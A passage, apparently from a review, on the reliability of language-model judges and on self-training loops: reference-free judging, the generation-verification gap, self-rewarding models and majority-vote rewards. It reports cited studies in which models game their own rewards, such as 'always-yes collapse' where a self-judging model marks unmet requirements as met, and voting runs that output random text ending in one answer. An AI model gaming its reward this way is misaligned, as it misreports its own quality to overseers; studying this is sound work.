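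Self-preference is therefore real in some models and tasks, but it is smaller than the raw gaps suggest and is sometimes reversed. The cause may not matter much to someone who relies on the score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of six models on tasks that the research group Epoch AI does itself, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If a model misses the same weaknesses when judging its work as it did when writing it, its own scores will hide such a shortfall, whether or not it favours itself.

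Leaving out judges from the same family as the model under test is an easy precaution. When Apartsin and Aperstein did so, no ranking changed and no model's score moved by more than 0.016. The precaution removes favouritism within a family but doesn't correct any mistakes that judges from different families share.

### Judging with and without the answer key

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured how much accuracy a judge loses when it has no reference answer. They used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a particular group of devices. A program had computed every correct answer from a database of 45,441 device records. Six question-answering systems, all built on the model Qwen3-14B, wrote 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. Three judge models then marked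 the answers under three conditions: with the correct answer, with the passages and database results that the system had retrieved, or with only the question and the system's answer.

Raw agreement is misleading here, because a judge that rejected everything would be right 79.6% of the time. Han and colleagues therefore used Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

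Without the key or the retrieved material, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the right verdict on 84.9% of the answers. Accepting answers at random at the same rate would have given the right verdict on 66.0%, so κ is about 0.189/0.340, or 0.56.

| Judge | κ with the correct answer | κ with retrieved material | κ with neither | Wrong answers accepted with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.576 | 0.557 | 11.1% |
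| Qwen3-14B | 0.673 | 0.226 | 0.087 | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.621 | 0.248 | 0.112 | 58.0% |

The retrieved passages barely helped Claude, since eight excerpts can't confirm a median taken over hundreds of papers. Without the answer key, its verdicts on comparisons between materials and on trends over the years were no better than chance (κ of at most 0.09). Claude also accepted 35.0% of the wrong answers to simple lookups in a single paper. A paper often reports several devices, so many of these answers may have been real figures for the wrong device.

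Even Qwen3-8B, a small model that runs on a single consumer graphics card, did better with the correct answer than Claude Opus 5.5 did without it. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) had found the same pattern using 1,200 model responses that people checked for correctness. Judges graded well only on questions they could answer themselves, a weakness that a good overall average can hide. A weaker judge with human-written references agreed with the human graders better than a stronger judge with model-written references.

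References don't always help, though. *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators* (Chang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) had ten older models score 500 texts in each of seven languages from 1 to 5, and compared the scores with the dataset's own ratings. Adding a reference answer to the prompt usually lowered the correlation. For glm-4-flash, it fell from 0.630 to 0.254 in English, while for the larger Qwen2.5-72B it rose slightly. The kind of question probably explains much of the conflict with the solar-cell results. The judge only has to compare two numbers when the answer is a median, because a median has one correct value. An open-ended task has many good answers, and a weak judge may mark one down just because it differs from the reference.

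### Where no answer key exists

For some outputs, the best available standard is what experienced people prefer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Four researchers scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Because people tend to agree after a discussion, comparing researchers within a pair would inflate any estimate based on their agreement. Baig and colleagues therefore compared each researcher with the other pair.

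Agreement measured this way was 53% before the discussions and rose to 68% for the revised judgements in which researchers reported strong confidence. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five left 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%. In 60% of these pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal the researchers preferred. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

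Agreement among such judges would reveal very little. Two judges with 60% accuracy and independent errors would be expected to agree on 52% of the pairs, which gives an agreement score of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. On 92 pairs, chance alone typically moves the score by about 0.10. About 2,500 pairs would be needed to put a score of 0.04 two standard errors above zero, and even a small shared bias would outweigh it. Methods based on agreement therefore work worst in the fields where people most lack an answer key.

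### When a ranking survives

Often the aim is only to find out which of several systems is best, and a judge can be good enough for that while its scores are badly off. Suppose a system answers a share q of the questions correctly, and the judge accepts a share h of its right answers and a share f of its wrong ones. The accuracy that the judge reports is

reported accuracy = f + (h − f) × q.

If h and f are the same for every system, and h is larger than f, reported accuracy rises with true accuracy. The ranking is then correct even if the reported accuracies are wrong. If f differs between systems, a worse system can score higher than a better one because the judge marks more of its mistakes as correct.

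This happened with the solar-cell questions. Without the answer key, Claude accepted only 6% to 11% of the wrong answers from systems that searched the text of papers, but 46.6% of those from the system that queried the database, perhaps because an exact figure from a database looks trustworthy. Claude estimated that system's accuracy at 66.4%, but the true figure was 52.6%. The system was still the best of the six, so the error exaggerated its lead but didn't change its rank. Claude put 13 of the 15 pairs of systems in the right order.

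The two Qwen judges did far worse. Both gave first place to the system that looked nothing up, although only 4.2% of its answers were right. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of that system's wrong answers, and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%. The system relied on Qwen3-14B's memory alone, so a judge that is the same model, or a smaller relative, may have accepted its wrong answers because it had learned the same errors. Qwen3-14B put 8 of the 15 pairs in the right order, about what a random ranking would achieve.

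An accurate total doesn't prove that the judge is good either. With the retrieved material, Claude estimated overall accuracy at 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%, even though it rejected a third of the right answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones. The two errors cancelled out because wrong answers were four times as common as right ones. On a set with more right answers, the same error rates would have made the total far too low.

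Averaging over many items reduces the effect of random mistakes. When Kanojia and colleagues checked their three translation metrics against human ratings from the previous year, each metric picked the better of two translations only 56% to 58% of the time. But the translations they selected with these metrics, after adding the penalty for wrong languages, worked well as substitute references for ranking whole systems. When they ranked 30 translation systems by how closely each system's output matched these substitutes, character by character, the rank agreement with human judges was 0.83, compared with 0.82 with human-written references.

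Averaging doesn't remove a bias towards a particular system. GPT-5.5 produced 23% of the substitute references and matched them more closely than any other system, although human judges ranked it eighth. The overall ranking was about as good as one based on human references, but it put the wrong system first, which matters to anyone choosing a single system.

Calculating true accuracy from reported accuracy requires values for h and f. Across all six systems, Claude without the key accepted 69.3% of right answers (h) and 11.1% of wrong ones (f), and it reported an accuracy of 23.0%. Solving the equation gives the true accuracy, q = (0.230 − 0.111) / (0.693 − 0.111), or 20.4%. But Han and colleagues knew the two rates only because they had the correct answers. Anyone without those answers would have to label a sample by hand, and do so for each system if the rates vary between systems as much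 as they did here.

A judge can reduce the number of hand-made labels needed to evaluate a model. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut that number by more than half.

Suppose a model answers 90 of every 100 questions correctly, and the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers but also 10 of the right ones, so the judge is also right 90% of the time. Everything it accepts is correct, so the only uncertainty left is about the 20 rejected answers, half of which are correct. Knowing the judge's verdict reduces the variance of a single label from 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, so 100 labels give as precise an estimate as 180 would without the judge. As the accuracy of the model and the judge approaches 100%, this gain approaches the limit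 of a factor of two. The limit matters most for the strongest models, since there is no better model to judge them. A developer who wants to know their accuracy, rather than just their rank, still needs at least half as many labels as without a judge.

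## Whether a model can improve by judging itself

A developer who has neither an answer key nor a better judge can still let the model score its own outputs and train it on those that score highest. A short argument concludes that this can't work:

1. A model's outputs carry no information about the target beyond what the model already holds.
2. When the same model selects among its outputs, the selection adds no information either.
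3. So training on the selected outputs can't improve the model.

The first two steps rest on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. In words: processing a signal can't increase the information that it carries about its source. Software may sharpen a blurred photograph of a number plate, but unless the software brings in knowledge of its own, the sharpened picture holds no more evidence about the true number than the blurred one did. In self-training, let T be the target, M the current model and M′ the model after a round of training. The theorem then gives

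I(T; M′) ≤ I(T; M),

where I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Generating, scoring and updating are all ways of processing M. The random draws in generation don't help, because they are independent of the target.

This holds only if the loop is closed to outside information, and most real loops are not. Somebody chooses the training questions and writes the judging instructions, and either can carry information about the target. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) draws a milder conclusion than step 3: because the process introduces no new information, it is unrealistic to expect it to improve a model indefinitely.

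### Having an answer and reaching it

Step 3 doesn't follow from the first two, because information theory ignores the work needed to derive an answer from the information that determines it. For example, a sudoku puzzle with only one solution already determines every missing digit, so the completed grid adds no information. The completed grid is still more useful to anyone who needs the digits, because they don't have to solve the puzzle.

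The rules of chess determine the best move in every position. AlphaZero's self-play added no information to those rules, yet it turned a network that moved at random into one that beat a champion program. However, the rules also determined the result of each game, an advantage that a self-judging language model lacks.

A language model can improve in the same sense if it uses extra computation to write and check many answers, then trains to give good answers at the first attempt. It can't work out a fact that its training data didn't imply, such as a stranger's date of birth. Whether self-judging helps therefore depends on whether the model recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them.

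### The generation-verification gap

Song and colleagues turned this into a quantity that can be measured. Write J for the average quality of a model's outputs, for instance the share that is correct. An evaluator E scores the outputs of a model M, and each output's probability is multiplied by a weight that depends on its score. The generation-verification gap is the resulting gain in average quality:

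gap(M, E) = J(M reweighted by E's scores) − J(M).

If M and E are the same model, this gap is the most one round of self-training can gain by copying the reweighted outputs perfectly. Measuring J requires the correct answers, so the gap can be used to study self-training but not to guide a training loop that has no references.

Suppose the model judges the same eight pencil solutions, five of them right, without the answer key. It accepts four of the five right solutions and one of the three wrong ones. Four of the five accepted solutions are right, so accuracy rises from 62.5% to 80% and the gap is 17.5 points.

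When a judge either accepts or rejects each answer, the gap on a single question depends only on the share q of answers that are right, the share h of right answers that the judge accepts, and the share f of wrong answers that it accepts.

gap = q(1 − q)(h − f) / (hq + f(1 − q))

In the example, q is 0.625, h is 0.8 and f is 1/3, which again gives a gap of 0.175. The gap is zero if the model's answers are all right or all wrong, because selection then can't change the share that are right. It is also zero if h equals f, as when the judge approves every answer. If the judge approves wrong answers more often than right ones, the gap is negative and the selected answers are less accurate than the full set.

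A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, and its few remaining errors are probably hard to spot. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible. In the pencil example, the relative gap is 17.5 out of 37.5 points, or 47%.

### Which models and tasks have a gap

In 2024, Song and colleagues measured the gap in seven families of open models, using versions not yet tuned to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. In one method, the model labelled the answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the score was its probability for "Correct". In another, the model reasoned in writing and then gave a score from 1 to 10.

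On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models had no positive gap with nearly every method, although they solved some of the problems. One exception came from a comparison of judging methods within the Qwen-2 family, where the model with 0.5 billion parameters gained 3.4 points with the "Correct" label, more than the model with 72 billion (2.4 points). The absolute gap did not grow steadily with model size. But the relative gap, at least with the written reasoning and the 1-to-10 score, grew steadily with the amount of computation used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Song and colleagues conjecture that each tenfold increase in that computation adds about the same amount to the relative gap, though the amount differs between model families.

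When models judged each other, the gap grew with the size of the judge and shrank with the size of the generator, because a stronger model's errors are harder to detect.

The task mattered as much as the model. Here are the results for three Qwen-2 models on trivia questions and on small sudoku puzzles with a 4-by-4 grid:

| Parameters | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
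|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.04 points | 0.6% | 0.04 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.07 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

On trivia, self-judging brought almost no gain at any model size. Song and colleagues had expected this, since a fact either appeared in a model's training data or did not, and reasoning about the answer adds little. On Sudoku, selection nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy. The smaller models gained nothing because they could not check the grids well enough, even though checking a grid is much easier than filling it in.

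### Why repeated rounds stop helping

Song and colleagues repeated the loop on school word problems with models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, and it did not last longer in larger models. When they used the "Correct" label as the score, the gap disappeared after one round.

The pencil example suggests why improvement saturates early. If the judge made fresh random mistakes in every round, at the same rates, accuracy would keep rising from 80% to 91% and then 96%. But if the judge always accepts the same wrong solution, only the kinds of solution it accepts remain after one round, so a second round removes nothing and accuracy stays at 80%. Self-training would therefore saturate early if a model's mistakes about its own answers mostly repeat from round to round.

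The models also lost variety. Song and colleagues measured the share of questions for which at least one of k answers was correct. Over successive rounds of training, this share rose for small k but fell for large k, so the trained model failed on some questions that the original would have solved given enough attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to identify rare correct answers and converged on common wrong ones.

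Some of the apparent improvement came from formatting rather than judgement. After the first round, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored higher than their original accuracy and the gap together could explain, because they had learned to write the final answer in the format the test required. In a study that reports only accuracy before and after training, this would look like self-improvement.

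Combining several ways of judging helped a little. When the largest Qwen-2 model kept only answers that passed all three of its checks, the gap was 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single check. The checks used different prompts, which evidently led to partly different mistakes.

### Facts a model recognises but can't recall

The trivia result fits the closed-loop argument, but *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, May 2026) complicates it. The researchers taught invented facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, to eight open models from four families, each with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models trained only on paraphrases of each fact. After each pass through the data, the researchers asked them to state the fact and to judge right and wrong versions of it.

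All the models learned to judge an invented fact before they could state it. With enough training, the gap between the two abilities usually closed, although it never did in one of the smallest models. Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, as the models soon failed to recall the invented facts but still recognised many of them.

Large commercial models showed the same pattern on real facts. GPT 5.4 gave the right score about half the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. When asked to judge a proposed score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. These figures aren't directly comparable, because random guessing would get half of the judgements right but almost none of the scores. Still, the model could evidently recognise results it often failed to recall.

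If GPT 5.4 judged its own answers equally well, 87% of those it accepted would be right. But Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores in the test. A model's own wrong answers are the ones it finds most plausible, so they are probably harder for it to reject. It may also give the same wrong answer every time, leaving no right answer to select. Song and colleagues tested models on their own answers, which may explain why they found almost no gap on trivia. Davidson and colleagues did not test self-training, so nobody has yet shown that it can exploit the gap they found.

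In their last experiment, they retrained the models on a new version of a fact. The models gave the new answer but accepted both versions as correct. The new data contained no statement that the old answer was now wrong. A model trained this way would accept outdated answers when judging itself.

### Holding a good answer and picking it

The eigenvalue experiment by Feng and colleagues distinguishes the answers a model can produce from those it ranks highest. For each matrix, they searched their network's possible outputs for several high-probability answers. Greedy decoding, the simplest procedure, takes the most probable next symbol at every step and so produces only one answer.

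| Candidates per matrix | At least one within 1% of the truth | Most probable candidate within 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy decoding) | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 34.9% | 19.7% |
| 10 | 43.1% | 19.5% |
| 25 | 53.2% | 19.3% |
| 50 | 60.4% | 19.2% |

With more candidates, the chance that at least one was good tripled, but the network's own pick became slightly worse. A wider search finds sequences that the network gives a higher probability, but in this task those sequences were no more accurate. The contrast was greater with a stricter tolerance of 0.5%. At least one of the 50 candidates was within that tolerance in 22.9% of cases, while the network's own pick was within it in 2.4% of cases.

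The figure of 60.4% partly reflects luck, since fifty near misses scattered around the right values will often include one that is closer. It also depends on picking the best candidate. Identifying one of 50 takes up to log₂ 50, or about 5.6, bits of information, and the network's probabilities supplied almost none of that. For eigenvalues, a program can supply it without a reference answer, because they can be calculated from the matrix, but no such program exists for trivia. Imperfect selection can still help, up to a threshold that Feng and colleagues calculate.

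The network could only output eigenvalues, so its "pick" was the most probable sequence, and nobody could ask it to check the result as they could with a language model. The table therefore shows that probability predicted quality poorly in this task, but not that a model which can reason about its own answers would do equally badly.

### Models that reward themselves

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, made a model's written judgements the training signal. They began with Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. They then repeated these steps:

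1. The model writes four answers to each new prompt.
2. It scores each answer out of 5 for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It does so three times, and the loop takes the average.
3. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a pair, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second.
4. The updated model writes and judges the answers in the next round.

GPT-4 compared answers from Yuan and colleagues' model with those from a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo. After the initial fine-tuning, Yuan and colleagues' model won 9.9% of the comparisons. One round of self-rewarding raised this to 15.4%, a second to 20.4% and a third to 23.0%. The third gain was about half the size of the second, and Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to stop eventually. The model's judgments also came to agree more closely with human rankings. The model did not improve at mathematics or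 logical reasoning.

This loop relied on input from outside the model. People had written the first examples, and the judging examples contained only verdicts that agreed with human rankings. A different model, Claude 2, compared successive versions during training to decide when to stop. GPT-4 also judged the final answers, so the result shows that they came closer to what GPT-4 prefers, but not necessarily that they became more correct.

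Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical explanation for the success of such loops. In their theory, the model gives no written verdict. The reward for an output is the logarithm of the probability that the model already assigns to it:

r(y) = log p(y).

Each round maximises this reward while keeping the new model close to the old one. In the ideal case, this raises every probability to the same power, greater than 1, and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the power is 2 and the model answers the pencil question with 33 in 62.5% of cases, 57 in 25% and 2 in 12.5%. After one round, these shares become 83%, 13% and 3%. After two rounds, the model answers 33 in 97% of cases.

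Suppose the model starts with a probability of 50% on 57, which is wrong, 40% on 33, which is right, and 10% on 2, which is also wrong. After three rounds, 57 has 86% and 33 has 14%. This process is called sharpening, and it raises the probability of whichever answer was most probable at the start.

The theorem that Fu and colleagues prove concerns the share of questions on which the model is still unsure of its own favourite answer after T rounds, meaning that the favourite's probability lies below a chosen threshold. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this share is at most

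(1/√n) × [1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)].

Here n is the number of training examples per round and c is the lowest probability a favourite ever has. The average of 1 divided by the favourite's probability, κ, measures the starting model's uncertainty. Only the second term in the brackets depends on κ, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. For example, with n = 10,000 and c = 0.04, each extra round divides that term by √21, or about 4.6. A single round may fail if the starting model is very uncertain, but several rounds overcome this.

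The formula doesn't refer to correct answers. The theorem explains why a self-rewarding model becomes more confident, but confidence improves accuracy only where the model's highest-ranked answers are better than its average ones. In the eigenvalue task, a network that always gave its highest-ranked answer out of 50 candidates would be right 19.2% of the time, slightly less often than with greedy decoding. The theorem doesn't cover the written judgements that Yuan and colleagues used, which can disagree with the model's probabilities. It applies more directly to rewards for confidence, and majority-vote rewards sharpen a model in a similar way.

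### A judge that learns to approve everything

Written judgements have their own weakness when training also changes the judge. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on requests with explicit requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel". Another model, DeepSeek-R1, turned each request into a checklist. The model in training wrote a response and then answered yes or no for each item, and its reward was the share of items it marked yes.

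A rule-based program scored the model independently, because it could test such requirements exactly. The model's score on a standard set of 541 requests fell from 73.9% to 55.1% after 400 steps of training on its own verdicts, although the reward it gave itself rose. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse.

The cause is visible if the change in the average reward is split into two parts:

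change in reward = change from different responses + change from a more lenient judge.

Suppose a response meets two of three requirements and earns 2/3. The model can raise this to 1 by meeting the third requirement or by wrongly marking it as met. With a separate judge, only the first is possible, because training can't alter the judge. When the same parameters both write and judge, a single update can do either, and the reward is the same. Dash and colleagues add that the judge shares the writer's tendencies, so it is likely to be overconfident about the responses the writer produces most easily.

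The remedy has three parts. The model judges each checklist item several times, which reduces random error. It also trains as a judge on examples whose correct labels are known and on its own recent responses where its repeated verdicts mostly agreed. A penalty lowers the probability of a yes verdict on an item when the response failed the checklist as a whole.

| Judge during training | Score | Training steps |
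|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 73.9% | 0 |
| The model itself, no safeguards | 55.1% | 400 |
| A fixed copy of the starting model | 73.8% | 200 |
| The model itself, with safeguards | 77.0% | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, a separate model | 82.4% | 200 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a separate model | 84.0% | 200 |
| Rule-based program | 87.2% | 200 |

The fixed copy neither helped nor did damage, so the model's initial verdicts contained almost nothing that could improve its responses. The 3.1 points gained with safeguards probably depended on the labelled examples, which brought in outside information, so the result doesn't contradict the closed-loop argument. Adding the model's own recent responses to the judge's training also helped. It raised the score from 74.8% or 75.6%, depending on the weight of the penalty, to 76.3% with the same number of votes per item. More votes raised it to 77.0%.

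The safeguarded runs lasted only 100 steps, whereas the collapse developed over 400, so the safeguards may only have delayed it. Dash and colleagues leave longer training to future work.

### The Countdown test

A similar experiment had a much better outcome. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 Countdown puzzles, in which the player must combine given numbers to reach a target. For instance, 5, 9 and 12 can make 33 as 5 × 9 − 12. Each model proposed an expression and then checked it using a second prompt, with instructions to confirm that the expression used each number exactly once, calculate the result and answer "True" or "False".

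Accuracy on new puzzles kept rising, and both models did better than when rewarded for confidence. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit the checker, but they recovered and no collapse followed.

The model's own verdict most likely supplied the reward in training, and a program with access to the true result only measured the outcome. One sentence in the paper could mean that the program computed the reward, in which case the model would not have judged itself at all. But He and colleagues describe the model's verdict as the proxy reward used in training, and they track how often it matched the program's. They also ran a separate comparison in which the program did supply the reward.

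Nevertheless, He and colleagues class this as an external reward, together with compilers and proof checkers, and argue that such checkers remain equally reliable as the model improves. That is true of a program that evaluates arithmetic, but not necessarily of a model that does so, because training can change its verdicts, as it did in the experiment by Dash and colleagues.

The recovery in the verdicts' accuracy, which settled somewhat above 50%, is also weaker evidence than it looks. A judge that labeled every expression "True" would have an accuracy equal to the share of correct expressions, so its accuracy would rise as the expressions improved. The steady rise in correct expressions is better evidence that the verdicts still carried a useful signal.

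Both experiments let the model get more reward by judging more leniently, so the shared parameters can't explain why only one of them collapsed. The difference more likely came from how well each model could check its work at the start. Checking a Countdown expression takes a few mechanical steps, each with a definite result. The checklist items were harder to judge. Even GPT-OSS-20B, a separate and stronger judge, marked 28% of unmet requirements as met. The fixed copy of Dash and colleagues' starting model produced no improvement, which suggests a gap close to zero.

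A comparison within the Countdown experiment supports this. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model improved with the detailed checking prompt but not with a shorter one that listed the same conditions. A version of the model tuned to follow instructions improved with both prompts, from above 60% to over 80%. The puzzles were the same, so the difference lay in how well the model carried out the check. But the two studies also differ in their models and rewards, and nobody has yet varied the difficulty of checking while holding the rest constant.

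### Using self-judgement as advice

Harder reasoning problems lie between these cases, since a model can judge its own flawed argument to be sound. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) had an eight-billion-parameter model write a solution, then criticise and revise it for up to 20 rounds. Without special training, the model gave its solutions higher and higher scores while their accuracy stagnated.

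The same model could often find an error when given a correct solution alongside its own. Wu and Raghunathan therefore trained the judge to imitate a copy of itself that had access to the reference solution. After this training, the judge could assess solutions to new problems without references. By the last round, the model solved 27.4% of difficult mathematics problems with the trained judge, compared with 20.6% with the untrained one. On science questions that the model had failed in all 32 earlier attempts, the share solved rose from 2.1% with the untrained judge to 21.0% with the trained one.

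They also tried using the model's criticism only as advice for the next revision, while known final answers determined the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning had already stopped improving this model, at 23.7% on a combined set of difficult problems. Training with its own untrained criticism raised its first-attempt accuracy to 29.8%, close to the 31.2% it reached with the trained judge. A lenient critic can waste a revision, but it can't raise the reward, because the final answer still has to match the key.

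## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A self-training loop can also do without written judgements and compute its reward directly from the model's answers or probabilities. Such an intrinsic reward needs no answer key, checking program or second model. The most common one is a majority vote. The model answers a question N times, and each solution y earns

r(y) = 1 if y ends in the most common answer, 0 otherwise.

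Five of the eight solutions to the pencil question ended in 33, so the vote gives the same rewards as the answer key. If five had ended in 57, the vote would have rewarded those instead.

*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, began this line of work. Before the test, the model trains on the test questions without their answers, using the majority vote among its own answers as the training signal. The trained model could beat that majority vote, and it came close to a model trained on the true answers.

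A flawed vote can still help, partly because it correctly gives many wrong solutions a reward of 0. Suppose eight solutions to a harder question contain the same wrong answer three times, the right answer twice and three other wrong answers once each. The vote wrongly rewards the three solutions that share an answer and wrongly gives 0 to the two right ones. But it correctly gives 0 to the three scattered errors, so three of the eight rewards are right even though the most common answer is wrong. As the model becomes more consistent, the scattered errors disappear, and so do these correct rewards.

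Other intrinsic rewards measure the model's confidence. He et al., who ran the Countdown experiment, compared four of these rewards with majority voting. In the formulas, L is the number of tokens in the output, and pₜ is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote at position t. Pₜ is the model's full distribution over possible tokens at that position, and Hₜ is the entropy of Pₜ. U is the uniform distribution. The KL divergence D(A‖B) measures how far distribution A is from distribution B.

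| Reward | Formula | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L | a likely output as a whole |
| Trajectory-level entropy | (1/L) Σ log pₜ | likely tokens on average |
| Token-level entropy | −(1/L) Σ Hₜ | little uncertainty at each position |
| Self-certainty | (1/L) Σ D(U‖Pₜ) | distributions far from uniform |

### One update, step by step

To analyse majority voting, He and colleagues start from an idealised update. In each round, the new model maximises

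average reward − β × D(new model‖current model).

The second term penalises moving away from the current model, and β sets the size of the penalty. Write p for an output's current probability and q for its new one. At the maximum, r − β log(q/p) must have the same value for every output, since otherwise shifting some probability from one output to another would improve the total. Rearranging gives

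q ∝ p × e^(r/β).

The reward is 1 for solutions that end in the majority answer and 0 for the rest. Each full step therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer (its probability divided by the probability of everything else) by e^(1/β).

Suppose this factor is 2, and the model gives a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% and other answers 25%. The odds of that wrong answer rise from 2:3 to 4:3, then 8:3, then 16:3.

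| Full steps | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% | 7% |

The right answer started only five points behind, but its share shrinks at the same rate as those of the other losing answers because the vote doesn't account for the margin.

### Where repeated updates lead

He and colleagues prove that the probability of the majority answer converges to 1 if the majority answer stays the same in every round and every actual update covers at least some fixed fraction of the full step. With full steps, the combined probability of all other answers eventually shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round, which is one half in the example. The final model produces only solutions that end in the original majority answer, in the same proportions as before. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*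 (2025) proves a similar result. For most of the confidence rewards, He and colleagues give a proof sketch that relies on further assumptions.

They tested the theorem by training on each of four mathematics problems separately, with 1,024 solutions per step. On every problem, the most common answer stayed the same throughout training, and its share of the votes rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

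The majority is less stable with fewer solutions, and He and colleagues normally used eight. In the example above, the right answer would win about 44% of the votes held among eight solutions, if the other answers are all different and ties break at random. A few early wins could give it a permanent lead. The theorem therefore predicts the result reliably only when the number of solutions is large or one answer is well ahead.

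If training on one question never affected the others, the theorem would also determine the final accuracy, which would equal the share of questions whose initial majority answer is right. Suppose the model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another, the one in the table, 35% of the time. Its average accuracy is 47.5%. After full sharpening, it is always right on the first and always wrong on the second, so the average rises to 50% and stays there. The model in *TTRL* did better than its original majority vote, so training on one question evidently can change the answers to others, for better or worse.

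### Early gains, then collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the smaller of their Countdown models, on DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems. One run rewarded answers that matched the model's majority vote, and another rewarded answers that matched the true ones. On three sets of competition problems, the voting run at first matched or beat the other. Its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising.

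They varied the randomness of sampling, the batch size, the number of solutions per question and the penalty for moving away from the original model. The trained model eventually degraded under nearly every setting. Even when they combined the most stable choices, it collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) had reported the same rise and fall in a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At the peak, voting had roughly doubled the model's accuracy on competition problems. On two of the three training sets, the peak was as high as with training on true answers. On DAPO, the hardest set, the model peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final performance with true answers, and then collapsed. It wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the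 question. This earns the maximum reward because the vote is unanimous when every solution ends in the same answer.

A large enough penalty for moving away from the original model should limit this. In the theorem, each round measures distance from the latest model, so the steps add up. If each round measured distance from the original model instead, the wrong answer in the table would stop at 57% with a β of 1.44. Shafayat and colleagues used 0.001, which makes the factor in the update formula e^1000, so their penalty could hardly limit how far the model moved.

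The confidence rewards failed in other ways. The reward that multiplies token probabilities favours short outputs. Ten tokens at 90% each give a product of 0.35, while a hundred tokens at 95% each give 0.006. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the model learned to write very short answers. The two entropy rewards average over tokens, so a model can raise them by padding its output with predictable text, and under these rewards the model began to repeat itself. Self-certainty and majority voting degraded most slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data.

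In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), longer training with self-certainty as the reward led to collapse in every setting. Majority voting gave lasting gains only to a model specialised in mathematics. A general model, Qwen2.5-3B, improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 steps.

A model can collapse on its training task and still keep its other abilities. *Co-rewarding* (2025) tested models on programming and general knowledge before and after they collapsed on mathematics. With majority voting, the scores were similar, probably because the models still reasoned in a mostly orderly way and only inserted a consistent wrong answer at the end. Rewards for certainty or low entropy instead concentrated probability on very few tokens. The random text in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment suggests that majority voting does not always preserve orderly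 reasoning either.

### Does training correct mistakes?

To find out whether the early gains come from corrected mistakes, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward rather than a vote. They then checked the answer the model gave when it always chose the most probable next token. Training changed two of these answers from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22 problems, the model just became more confident in its earlier answer.

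Training on one problem could still correct another. He et al. chose six problems on which the model's most confident solutions were mostly wrong, and trained on each separately. The model's answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. However, direct training had also corrected these two problems earlier, and the model's most confident solutions to both were usually right. The experiment therefore shows that sharpening can carry over to other problems, but not how often it helps on a typical one.

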